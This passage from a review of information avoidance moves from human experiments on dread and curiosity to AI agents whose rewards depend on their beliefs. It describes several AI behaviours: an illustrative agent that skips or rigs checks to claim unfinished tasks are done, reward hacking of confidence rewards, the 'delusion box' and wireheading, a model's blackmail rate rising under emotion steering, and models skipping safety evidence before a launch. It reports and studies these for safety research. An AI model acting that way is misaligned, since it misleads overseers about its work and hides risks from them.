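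The avoidance also affected trading. When a recently bought stock had gained, investors were about half a percentage point more likely to trade some other stock, an increase of about a tenth over the usual rate. The effect disappeared among investors who had logged in equally often, so people who did not want to see one loss apparently neglected the rest of their portfolio.

### Herpes tests and lottery prizes

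In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) offered 194 sexually active students, aged 18 to 25, tests for two herpes simplex viruses. Type 1 usually causes cold sores, while type 2 usually affects the genitals. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2014), the students saw graphic pictures that made clear which type was worse.

The researchers tried to remove every reason to refuse a test except the result itself. The subjects had already given blood when they made their choice, so a fear of needles could not affect it (Claremont Graduate University, 2014). According to Claremont McKenna College's *Is ignorance really bliss?*, they had to give up $10 to avoid a test. About 5 percent paid to avoid the test for type 1, and about 16 percent to avoid the test for type 2.

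Type 1 is the more common virus, so its test was more likely to bring bad news. Yet three times as many people avoided the type 2 test, which suggests that they cared more about how bad the news might be than about how likely it was. This fits Kőszegi's result that anxious patients accept news when the stakes are low enough and refuse it only when they are higher.

The herpes result, however, was useful because someone who tests positive can protect their partners. People who refuse it therefore give up more, but they may also have a different motive. A person who does not know that they are infected has nothing awkward to tell a partner. The $10 does not show whether someone would dread the infection or that conversation.

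Ganguly and Tasoff ran a separate experiment in which the information had no practical use. Subjects held a lottery ticket and could pay to learn the result now instead of later. *Fantasy and Dread* reports that they were more likely to pay when the prize was larger. Someone who savours a large prize might pay because knowing they had won would let them enjoy it fully while they waited. But someone who finds large prizes more interesting would also pay, so the experiment does not separate savouring from curiosity.

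Golman and colleagues tried to vary these motives separately in five experiments with 2,361 people. They found the curiosity that their theory predicts, and also found that people wanted an answer more when they expected it to be favourable. The same person may therefore be both curious about an answer and afraid of it, in which case their choice shows only which motive was stronger.

### Twelve minutes before an electric shock

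In *Beliefs and Utility*, Falk and Zimmermann (2016) exposed subjects at the University of Bonn to a risk of painful but harmless shocks that they could do nothing to avoid. Each subject picked five sealed envelopes from a set of ten, half of which held red cards. In the basic version, a subject with at least three red cards would receive 30 shocks after a wait of 15 minutes. The chance of this was exactly one half. Another group of subjects, asked how much they would need to be paid to undergo the shocks, wanted €8.30 on average.

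The subjects could learn the result immediately or after 12 minutes. Some could instead choose between learning it all at once and seeing one card every three minutes. Across all versions, 376 people took part.

| Choice | Number of subjects | Share choosing to know everything at once |
|---|---|---|
| Now or in 12 minutes, with nothing to do | 92 | 76% |
| Now or in 12 minutes, after a quiz has stopped | 30 | 80% |
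| Now or in 12 minutes, with the quiz continuing | 30 | just under 50% |
| Now or one card at a time | 93 | about 90% |

Most people wanted to know, but the share depended heavily on whether they had something else to think about. With the electrodes in front of them and no distraction, they could hardly forget the shocks, so waiting for the news helped little. When the quiz distracted them, about half preferred to wait.

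To check whether these subjects merely wanted to concentrate on the quiz, Falk and Zimmermann repeated its two versions with a €2 prize instead of the shocks. When the quiz continued, 69 percent wanted to know immediately, compared with 62 percent when it did not. The groups had only 29 people each, but the contrast with the shock results was statistically significant. Falk and Zimmermann suggest that people at risk of Huntington's disease may refuse a test for a similar reason, so that they can get on with their lives without thinking about the disease.

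These choices count against several models. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people should prefer to wait, because early news removes their freedom to believe they will escape the shocks. Theories in which people enjoy suspense imply that people should like seeing the cards one by one. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory fits the choices better, because its agent never prefers late news and always dislikes news in pieces. But distraction plays no role in it, and it can explain the quarter of subjects who chose to wait only if they did not care about the timing.

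The dislike of receiving news in pieces is also weaker evidence for Kőszegi and Rabin than it first appears. Seeing one card at a time delays the full answer, so Falk and Zimmermann compared the 90 percent of subjects who refused to see the cards that way with the 76 percent who refused to wait. The gap is significant, but some theories of disappointment also predict it without assuming dread. An earlier experiment by Zimmermann found no such dislike when the news was about money. The abstract of Falk and Zimmermann's published paper, *Attention and Dread* (2024), reports the preference for early news and the effect of distraction.

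Confusion does not seem to explain the results. In some versions, the chance of the shocks was below 1 percent or above 99 percent. The subjects whom Falk and Zimmermann questioned gave answers showing that they had noticed the difference, but it did not significantly affect their choices. This is hard to explain with any theory based on beliefs, because a person who is 99 percent sure of a shock has almost nothing left to learn. If dread or hope were behind the choice, the preference should have become much weaker.

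The preference for early news may have weakened without changing subjects' choices. Early news was free, so subjects who slightly preferred it chose the same way as those who badly wanted it. Falk and Zimmermann had some evidence against complete indifference. The computer preselected one of the two options, and indifferent subjects might have been expected to leave it selected, but which option was preselected had no measurable effect. To measure the strength of the preference, they would have had to attach a price to the choice, as Ganguly and Tasoff did.

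A survey described in PsyPost's *The psychology behind why we pay to avoid uncertainty* supports the idea that waiting is unpleasant. Losses affected people's feelings about twice as much as gains after the event, and the imbalance was about three times larger while they were waiting. The researchers call this "dread aversion". But even strong dread does not by itself make people avoid news. If dread is proportional to the probability of the loss, the effects of good and bad news cancel out.

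### Lotteries, skewed news and wishful thinking

In Kreps and Porteus's model, drawing a lottery early is equivalent to revealing early the result of a lottery already drawn. Kirby Nielsen tested this in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information* (2020). Her subjects preferred early answers more strongly when they chose between sources of information about a settled outcome than when they chose between lotteries that would take place in stages. The probabilities and dates were equivalent, so a utility function over beliefs cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is that people are more curious about a fact that already exists than about one that does not exist yet.

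Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Yeşim Orhun and Collin Raymond studied which kind of partial news people prefer in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* (2023). Suppose someone has an even chance of winning a prize and can choose one of two signals.

| | Good message | Bad message |
|---|---|---|
| Signal A | Certain to win (probability 1/3) | 25% chance of winning (probability 2/3) |
| Signal B | 75% chance of winning (probability 2/3) | Certain to lose (probability 1/3) |

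Their subjects generally preferred signals like A, which can confirm good news but leave some hope after bad news. Schweizer and Szech's best test for Huntington's disease has the same form. In the simple version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the two signals are equally good because they move the chance of winning by the same amount on average. The patient with square-root utility would prefer A, but she would rather have no signal. Most of these subjects, however, preferred more information to less. A utility function that is concave at pessimistic beliefs and convex at optimistic ones could produce both the preference for signals like A and the preference for more information.

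All of these experiments test which information people choose, and provide little evidence about whether they then believe it. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which meant that a shock might follow whatever they answered. People were worse at recognizing those patterns, and the bias was smaller when the patterns were clearer.

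This is direct evidence that fear can change beliefs, as the models of Akerlof and Dickens and of Brunnermeier and Parker assume. A Bayesian with accurate priors would have no reason to misread the threatening patterns more often. It also fits Falk and Zimmermann's finding that few people delayed the news to stay hopeful, since a red card is unambiguous and a subject who expected to see one might have found it hard to believe anything else. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to test that explanation.

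### Savouring and dread in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for anticipation in brain activity, which does not depend on self-reports. In *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread* (2006), Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned people waiting for shocks to the foot. Some chose a stronger shock soon over a weaker one later, as Loewenstein's model of dread allows. In these people, parts of the brain that respond to pain were more active during the wait.

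Animals also seek information that they cannot use. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported that monkeys waiting for water preferred to see a symbol that revealed whether the drink would be large or small, even though the symbol did not change the drink. Dopamine neurons, which respond to unexpected rewards, also responded to the prospect of this information.

Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues proposed an explanation in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) that combines Loewenstein's idea of savouring with reinforcement learning, a theory of how animals and machines learn from rewards. The theory centres on the prediction error, the difference between what an agent gets and what it expected. In their model, an unexpectedly good signal makes the agent savour the coming reward more intensely.

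A simplified version shows why this matters. Suppose that a reward is worth 1 to look forward to, that its probability is p, and that a good signal increases savouring in proportion to the surprise, 1 − p. Without the signal, anticipation is worth p. With it, the agent has nothing to savour after bad news, but after good news its anticipation is worth 1 + c(1 − p), where c measures the strength of the boost. The average gain from the signal is

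cp(1 − p)

If c is zero, the gain disappears. If c is 1 and the chance of the reward is one half, the signal raises the value of anticipation from 0.5 to 0.75. A longer wait leaves more time for savouring, which makes the signal more attractive. Iigaya and colleagues found this effect in people waiting for pleasant pictures, and their model also reproduced earlier results from pigeons and monkeys.

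The same formula with a minus sign describes dread. If surprise makes a coming harm more frightening, the signal lowers the value of anticipation by cp(1 − p), so the agent should avoid the signal. The simplified version predicts that people seek news about rewards and avoid news about harms. Ganguly and Tasoff's findings match the direction of this prediction, but most of Falk and Zimmermann's subjects wanted early news about a harm.

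In *The value of what's to come* (2020), Iigaya and colleagues scanned people making choices of this kind. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, tracked the value that the model assigned to anticipation. Activity in the dopamine-producing midbrain tracked the signals that the model predicts will boost that value, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory and imagination, appeared to link the two regions. The model's quantities therefore correspond to brain activity, though other models with similar quantities might fit as well. The waits in the study lasted seconds, while a person at risk of Huntington's disease may wait for decades.

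People also differ in what makes them curious. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity* (2019), Kenji Kobayashi and colleagues gave participants two lotteries that both counted towards their earnings and let them learn the result of only one in advance. Some usually chose to learn about the more uncertain lottery, and others about the one with the higher expected prize. People who cared only about their beliefs about total earnings would not distinguish between the lotteries in this way. The researchers could explain the choices by assuming that people savour each prize separately, and that the pleasure grows unevenly as a prize becomes more certain.

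## Artificial agents with rewards that depend on beliefs, 2010 to 2026

Whether people's utility depends on their beliefs has to be inferred from their choices, but researchers can often read an artificial agent's reward directly because somebody wrote it. Most rewards depend only on what happens in the world, and an agent that plans well for such a reward has no reason to avoid free information. Computer scientists also use belief-dependent rewards, which depend on the agent's probability distribution over states instead of on the true state.

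### Planning when the state is hidden

The standard model of an agent that cannot see everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent gets an observation that gives it some information about the new state. The agent's belief b assigns a probability b(s) to each state, and the agent updates b by Bayes' rule.

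The agent's aim is to maximize its total reward over many steps. The value of a belief with n steps left is

V(b, n) = max over a of { ρ(b, a) + γ · Σ Pr(o | b, a) · V(b′, n − 1) }

Here b′ is the belief after action a and observation o, the sum runs over the possible observations, and γ discounts later rewards. The immediate reward is an average over states:

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a)

This is linear in b, so the argument behind Good's theorem applies at each step in turn, and V is convex in b for any number of remaining steps. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) credits the result for finitely many steps to Smallwood and Sondik (1973) and adds that V is still convex when the number of steps is infinite. A free observation that does not change the state therefore cannot lower the agent's expected reward.

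### Rewards for knowing

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, pointed out that some tasks can't be described by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, a robot looking for a hidden object can work out the object's location without seeing it, by searching every place but one. Such a reward can't reflect this success, because only the robot's belief has changed. They therefore let the reward ρ(b, a) be any function of the belief b and called the result a ρPOMDP.

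The usual choice is negative entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and for N states the reward is

ρ(b) = log₂N + Σ b(s) · log₂b(s)

With two states, this is 0 when they are equally likely, 0.28 when the agent is 80 percent sure of one of them, and 1 when it is certain. The function is convex, and Araya-López and colleagues prove that V stays convex whenever ρ is. Information raises such an agent's expected reward even if the agent can do nothing with it.

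They considered the objection that information is only a means to an end, so a well-designed problem should reward that end instead. They answered that designers sometimes separate gathering information from acting on it. Someone who sends a robot to watch or explore an area may not know what it will find, and so cannot say in advance what the findings will be worth.

*No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) uses a more general reward, the expected reward from the state plus λ times an information reward. Designers normally make λ positive, but the agent can also maximize this sum when λ is negative. Suppose the agent guesses which of two equally likely states is true, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its information reward is the negative entropy of its belief when it guesses. The table shows its expected reward.

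| λ | No check | 80 percent accurate check | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| −0.6 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| −1.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

At −0.6 the agent refuses the perfect check but accepts the less accurate one, like the patient with two treatments and square-root utility. At −1.2 it refuses both and guesses.

A designer might choose a negative λ to discourage an agent from learning something. For example, an employer who wants an agent to sort job applications without working out how old the applicants are could reward it for staying uncertain about their ages. Removing clues about age from the applications would usually be simpler.

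Araya-López and colleagues considered only convex rewards, partly because their algorithms, like others of the time, built up V from flat pieces that touch it from below, which works only if V is convex. *Optimal Sensing via Multi-armed Bandit Relaxations in Mixed Observability Domains* (2016) points out that a planner that searches forward from its current belief has no extra difficulty with nonlinear rewards. Information-averse agents are therefore no harder to build than curious ones, although some newer methods would not suit them. *Convex Is Back* (2025), for example, uses the convexity of V to help train neural networks, and V need not be convex for an agent with a negative λ.

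### Active inference and curiosity

In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent chooses actions to minimize expected free energy. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) describes this as maximizing the sum of two terms. "Pragmatic value" is higher when the agent expects the observations it prefers. "Epistemic value" is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. It is never negative, and is zero only when the observation could not change the agent's beliefs, so on its own it makes the agent seek information.

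Wei shows that the epistemic value term compensates for a weakness in the agent's planning. The agent evaluates a fixed sequence of actions as if it would learn nothing along the way, so it overlooks the ordinary benefit of adapting later actions to what it finds. Epistemic value restores part of that benefit, and the agent's behaviour approximates that of an ideal POMDP planner. However, the agent can also neglect its task to collect more information.

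Wei also proves that the active inference reward is concave in the belief. In Kőszegi's model, concavity made the patient avoid news, but here it arises because the reward measures how much the agent is about to learn, and an uncertain agent has more left to learn.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each bit it learns, and a perfect check will reveal which of two equally likely answers is right, so the check is worth 1 point. If the agent first hears a hint that is 80 percent accurate, the check will teach it only 0.72 bits. If the hint counts as learning, the agent earns the other 0.28 points from the hint and loses nothing. If the hint does not count, the agent should refuse to hear it, much as a reader may refuse to hear how a novel ends. Active inference counts every observation, so this problem would arise only if a designer rewarded learning from some sources and not others.

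Curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning work similarly. An agent typically receives them for reaching unfamiliar situations or making prediction errors, so it goes where it still has something to learn. A reward for correct predictions has the opposite effect, because the agent can do well by staying where nothing happens. Critics of active inference call this the dark-room problem. Both of Wei's terms, which an agent rewarded only for correct predictions lacks, help against it, because the agent learns nothing in a dark room and may not find the observations it prefers there.

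### An agent that earns its reward by being confident

A reward can also make an agent avoid information when nobody intended it. The following case is an illustration and not a reported incident.

A company runs an agent on long tasks and does not want to inspect every result, so it gives the agent a reward of 1 when the agent's confidence that a task is done is at least 0.9, and 0 otherwise. The agent's confidence is calibrated, so 90 percent of the tasks it rates at 0.9 are done. Before it reports, the agent can run a free and perfect check of whether the task is done.

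At a confidence of 0.9, the agent earns 1 if it does not check. If it checks, its confidence rises to 1 nine times in ten and falls to 0 otherwise, so it would earn 0.9 on average, and it therefore chooses not to check. At a confidence of 0.5, it earns nothing without checking and 0.5 on average if it checks, so it checks.

| Confidence now | No check | Perfect check | Best possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
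| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

The last column shows what the agent could earn if it designed the check itself. If its confidence started at 0.5, its best check would pass every finished task and one in nine unfinished ones, so that a pass would raise its confidence to exactly 0.9. If it started at 0.8, the check would pass every finished task and four in nine unfinished ones. At 0.9 or above, a check that gives no information is best.

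The agent can create such a lenient check itself by running many small tests and stopping as soon as its confidence that the task is finished reaches 0.9. None of the tests is rigged and the agent updates correctly on all of them, but one in ten of the tasks for which it earns the reward will be unfinished.

Even if the agent could finish the task after a failed check, it might not look. It would earn 1 whether or not it looked, so any effort needed to finish the task would deter it from looking. The company, however, would gain from every check.

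This behaviour comes from the jump in the reward at 0.9, not from dread. If the company instead paid for tasks that were actually done, the agent would expect 0.9 whether or not it checked, and would benefit from checking if it could fix what it found. The company could also start from a fixed payment of 1 and subtract the square of the difference between the agent's confidence and the truth, a standard penalty called the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9, the agent would then expect 0.91 without the check and 1 with it. Under either scheme, someone has to find out whether at least some of the tasks were done, which is the work the company wanted to avoid.

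Developers already use confidence thresholds for a different purpose, to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues call these thresholds brittle in *Value of Information* (2026). Their agent instead compares the expected benefit of an answer with the burden on the user, and it matched or outperformed agents with the best hand-tuned settings. A confidence threshold used this way does not determine the agent's reward, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid the answer.

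The illustration also assumes that the agent stays calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes language models that learned to exploit rewards meant to make their confidence accurate. In examples from the end of one training run, the models mostly stated a confidence of 70, regardless of their response. An agent that can report whatever number earns the most reward does not need to avoid a check, because it can ignore the result.

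### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared what four idealized agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can decide what it observes.

| The agent values | Uses the box? | Effect on what it observes |
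|---|---|---|
| A reward signal | Yes, to set the signal to its maximum | It can still see everything else |
| A goal defined by its observations | Yes, to fake those observations | It blinds itself |
| Correct predictions | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence | It blinds itself |
| Knowledge of its environment | Not consistently | It keeps looking |

The agent that values correct predictions is the clearest case of information avoidance, because it replaces true observations, which might surprise it, with ones it can foresee. The reward-seeking agent has no such reason to stop observing the world. Ring and Orseau argue that if the world can also damage the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent behaves like one that only wants to survive, and so it has a use for information about threats. Agents that replace true observations then face a conflict, because they may miss a danger.

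The utility of the first three agents depends on what they observe or predict, whereas Kőszegi's patient cares about what she believes. She could use the box only to block the real result, not to comfort herself. If she programmed it to report that she was healthy, she would know that it would say so whether or not she was, and as a Bayesian she would learn nothing from the report.

In 2012, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Ring and Orseau by proposing that an agent's utility depend on the state of the world according to the agent's own model, and not directly on its observations. Such an agent uses its model to predict that using the box will not improve the world outside. If the agent's utility is an average over the states in that model, then its utility is linear in its beliefs, as in an ordinary POMDP, so the agent also welcomes free information.

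Hibbard's later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, acknowledges that this requires an accurate model. It adds that an agent with a bad model would have more basic problems and might, for example, mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

The proposal works if the agent judges each plan by its current model. A program could instead compute the reward at each step from the agent's beliefs at that step. For a Bayesian agent, the two methods agree on average, by the law of iterated expectations. But an agent that can interfere with how it forms its beliefs could earn more reward by making them more optimistic. Tom Everitt and colleagues later distinguished between tampering with a reward function and tampering with the information it receives, and proposed ways to remove the incentive for each.

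### Training language models to be confident

Developers have begun to train language models with rewards computed from the models' own confidence. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics and science questions without telling them which answers were right. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The only reward was the negative entropy of these probabilities, averaged over the response. On a set of hard competition problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 11 to 27 percent, while a reward for correct formatting alone raised it to 16 percent.

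Negative entropy is convex, so a Bayesian with this reward would seek information. But training changes the model's probabilities, and can make it more confident without giving it any evidence. Suppose a model is 60 percent sure of one of two answers, which leaves 0.97 bits of entropy. If training makes it 99 percent sure, only 0.08 bits remain. A perfect check would have raised its reward by 0.97 before the training, but would now raise it by only 0.08, so a small penalty for checking would be enough to stop it. This resembles the optimal expectations model, in which people adopt a pleasant belief and then lose interest in testing it.

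He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several rewards of this type and found that performance rose and later collapsed under all of them. They show that these rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to answer, which helps when its first guess is usually right and does harm when it is usually wrong. Performance did not collapse when the set of training problems was small, or when the model was instead rewarded for passing a check that did not depend on its confidence.

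In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model trained directly to increase its own certainty improved for a while and then collapsed. A method that used certainty only to compare the model's responses with one another remained stable.

These results show that rewarding confidence can make a model's confidence diverge from its accuracy. They do not show that the models avoid evidence, because the models had nothing to look up. The entropy in these rewards also measures uncertainty about the next token, not about the world, so it may be high when a model is sure of an answer but unsure how to phrase it.

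### Emotion in language models

A language model might also acquire utility from beliefs without a reward that depends on beliefs. It first learns to predict text written by people, many of whom describe dread, hope and news they would rather not hear. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, but it may keep some of what it learned about how people behave.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity, and derived a pattern of activity, or "vector", for each emotion. The patterns responded to meaning and not only to words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the pattern for terror was stronger if the dose was dangerous.

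They then asked the model to choose between the two activities in every pair from a list of 64. Activities that evoked the "blissful" pattern tended to rank high, and those that evoked the "hostile" pattern tended to rank low. Adding the blissful pattern to the model's activations while it read about an activity raised that activity's score enough that its chance of being chosen in an even match would rise from 50 to 77 percent. Adding the hostile pattern would lower that chance to 15 percent.

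Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that the model has learned to represent emotions without having them. They argue that fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a whole episode, while these patterns only affect what the model writes, as any other feature of the text does. They acknowledge that the effects can be large. In one simulated scenario, strengthening the "desperate" pattern and suppressing the "calm" one raised the rate at which the model used blackmail from 22 to 72 percent.

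Belief-based utility does not require the model to feel anything. An agent has a reason to refuse free information if its choices depend on its future beliefs in the right way, and a pattern that only affects outputs could be enough to create that dependence. The objection about duration is more relevant, because dread gives a patient a reason to avoid a test result by lasting until the illness comes. Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns that followed the emotion relevant to the current passage, but no lasting activity that represented the assistant's own mood. They note that the model could still keep track of a mood by looking back at earlier text.

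### What models say and what they choose

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's stated preferences among activities it did not have to do. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared such statements with models' behavior in a virtual environment and found that the two were correlated, more closely in some models than in others. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose.

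They found that, when choosing between questions to answer, the models strongly avoided those whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The size of the effect implies that, other things being equal, the models would choose an ordinary question over one of these about six times in seven. This resembles information avoidance, but the models were in the position of Caplin and Leahy's doctor, who would give the bad news, rather than the patient, who would receive it. The models also preferred questions in a distressed tone, which a general dislike of unpleasant subjects would not predict.

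*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this more directly by asking four models to decide whether to launch an AI system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. A model could inspect evidence about the system's safety before deciding, or launch without it.

In a smaller experiment on 50 of these scenarios, Tafveez varied the price of looking at the evidence and the consequences of a bad finding. The table shows how often the models looked.

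| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty to act on the finding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, with a duty to fix problems | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Free, with a duty and possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

All four models always looked at the evidence when it was free and came with no conditions. The drop for o3 in the third row is mostly a response to the threat of losing the launch and its 100 points, since the duty alone had a much smaller effect. An agent with ordinary utility would also avoid evidence if asking for it put its reward at risk.

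The models also inspected the evidence more often when the possible problem was more serious. In the main experiment, o3 inspected it 15 percent of the time when the problem was negligible and 89 percent when it was severe. Kőszegi's anxious patient does the reverse, accepting small news but refusing serious news. Evidence is also more useful when the problem is more serious, so this result does not rule out a weak aversion to looking, but it shows that usefulness had the stronger influence.

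The models' explanations are less informative than their choices. Almost all the explanations described an expected-value calculation, and no model that skipped the evidence stated a preference not to know. If every problem led to a failed launch, the evidence would be worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, or 15 points at a probability of 10 percent and 105 at 70 percent. A model that made this calculation should respond strongly to the probability, but raising it from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Whether the prompt mentioned a named report often influenced the models' choices, but their explanations frequently omitted this. Tafveez warns that the models may still have had a motive not to know, even though they didn't state one.

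Models can also fail to use information without deliberately avoiding it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed solutions to programming tasks where agents would find them. On one benchmark, when agents found a solution but did not use it, they failed to mention it more than 96 percent of the time. The agents did not seem to suspect a trap. They used the solutions more often when they had more room to reason, which would be surprising if they were deliberately avoiding them.

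Models may even look at information when they should not. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), an agent can read records and then travel back in time to change one event, but it cannot change anything it has read about. In one story, a dance needs a dragon head, and there is a 70 percent chance that the head was left behind. An agent that travels back without looking can load the head itself and always succeeds. If it first looks at a photograph of the hall, there is a 70 percent chance that it will see the head was left behind, and it can then no longer load it. Looking therefore lowers its chance of success from 100 to 30 percent.

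One of the five models read the harmful record in 4 percent of episodes. The other four did so in 28 to 72 percent, although three of them understood the rule well enough to recognize afterwards that the change had become impossible. A reminder beside every record reduced the rate for those three to between 1 and 6 percent, even though it did not say what the record would prevent. The models mistakenly treated the observations as free in Good's sense, when in fact looking removed an option, as it did when Costello lit his match.

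None of these experiments offered a model news it could not use. To find evidence of dread, researchers would have to let an agent open or ignore a free message about an outcome it could not change, and vary how bad the news might be. Falk and Zimmermann ran this kind of experiment on people, using electric shocks.

### Would training remove an aversion to information?

Developers have a good reason to remove information avoidance from an agent, because an agent that ignores useful evidence does worse at its task. Training also strengthens whatever does better. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) finds that language models gather information efficiently and choose broadly in line with expected utility theory. They also seem to copy human tastes less when doing so lowers their expected payoff. In *Mimicry without understanding*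 (2026), 37.5 percent of model runs followed a human preference for a particular currency when this did not reduce the expected payoff, but only 17 percent did when it halved the payoff.

The weak point in this argument is that training responds to the reward, which may not measure the loss. The agent with the 0.9 threshold gets more reward by refusing the check, so further training on that reward would make it refuse more reliably. An aversion to useless news would not lower an agent's score, so training for performance would not tend to remove it. To correct either behavior, developers would have to notice it and change what they reward.

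An information-averse agent might not correct its own aversion. A dynamically inconsistent agent has a reason to change itself, or at least to bind its later choices, but an information-averse agent can be dynamically consistent. If it judges a proposed change by its current reward, it will expect to get less reward after the change, because the new version would look at evidence. A patient might gladly take a pill that cured her dread because she would then feel better, but an agent whose reward is simply a function of its beliefs has no separate feeling to cure.

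Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that models can acquire preferences nobody intended. Developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, but the models tested avoided tedious work and preferred questions that let them write what they would have written if left alone. These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models, so better training had not removed them.

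A dislike of tedious work is a preference about what to do and does not imply a dislike of learning anything. In the closest test so far, four models always looked at free evidence when nothing was at stake in asking for it. Anticipation also requires a wait, which a model that answers a question in a single turn does not have. If an agent works on a task for days and its reward at each step depends on how confident it is, the wait can affect what it chooses to find out.
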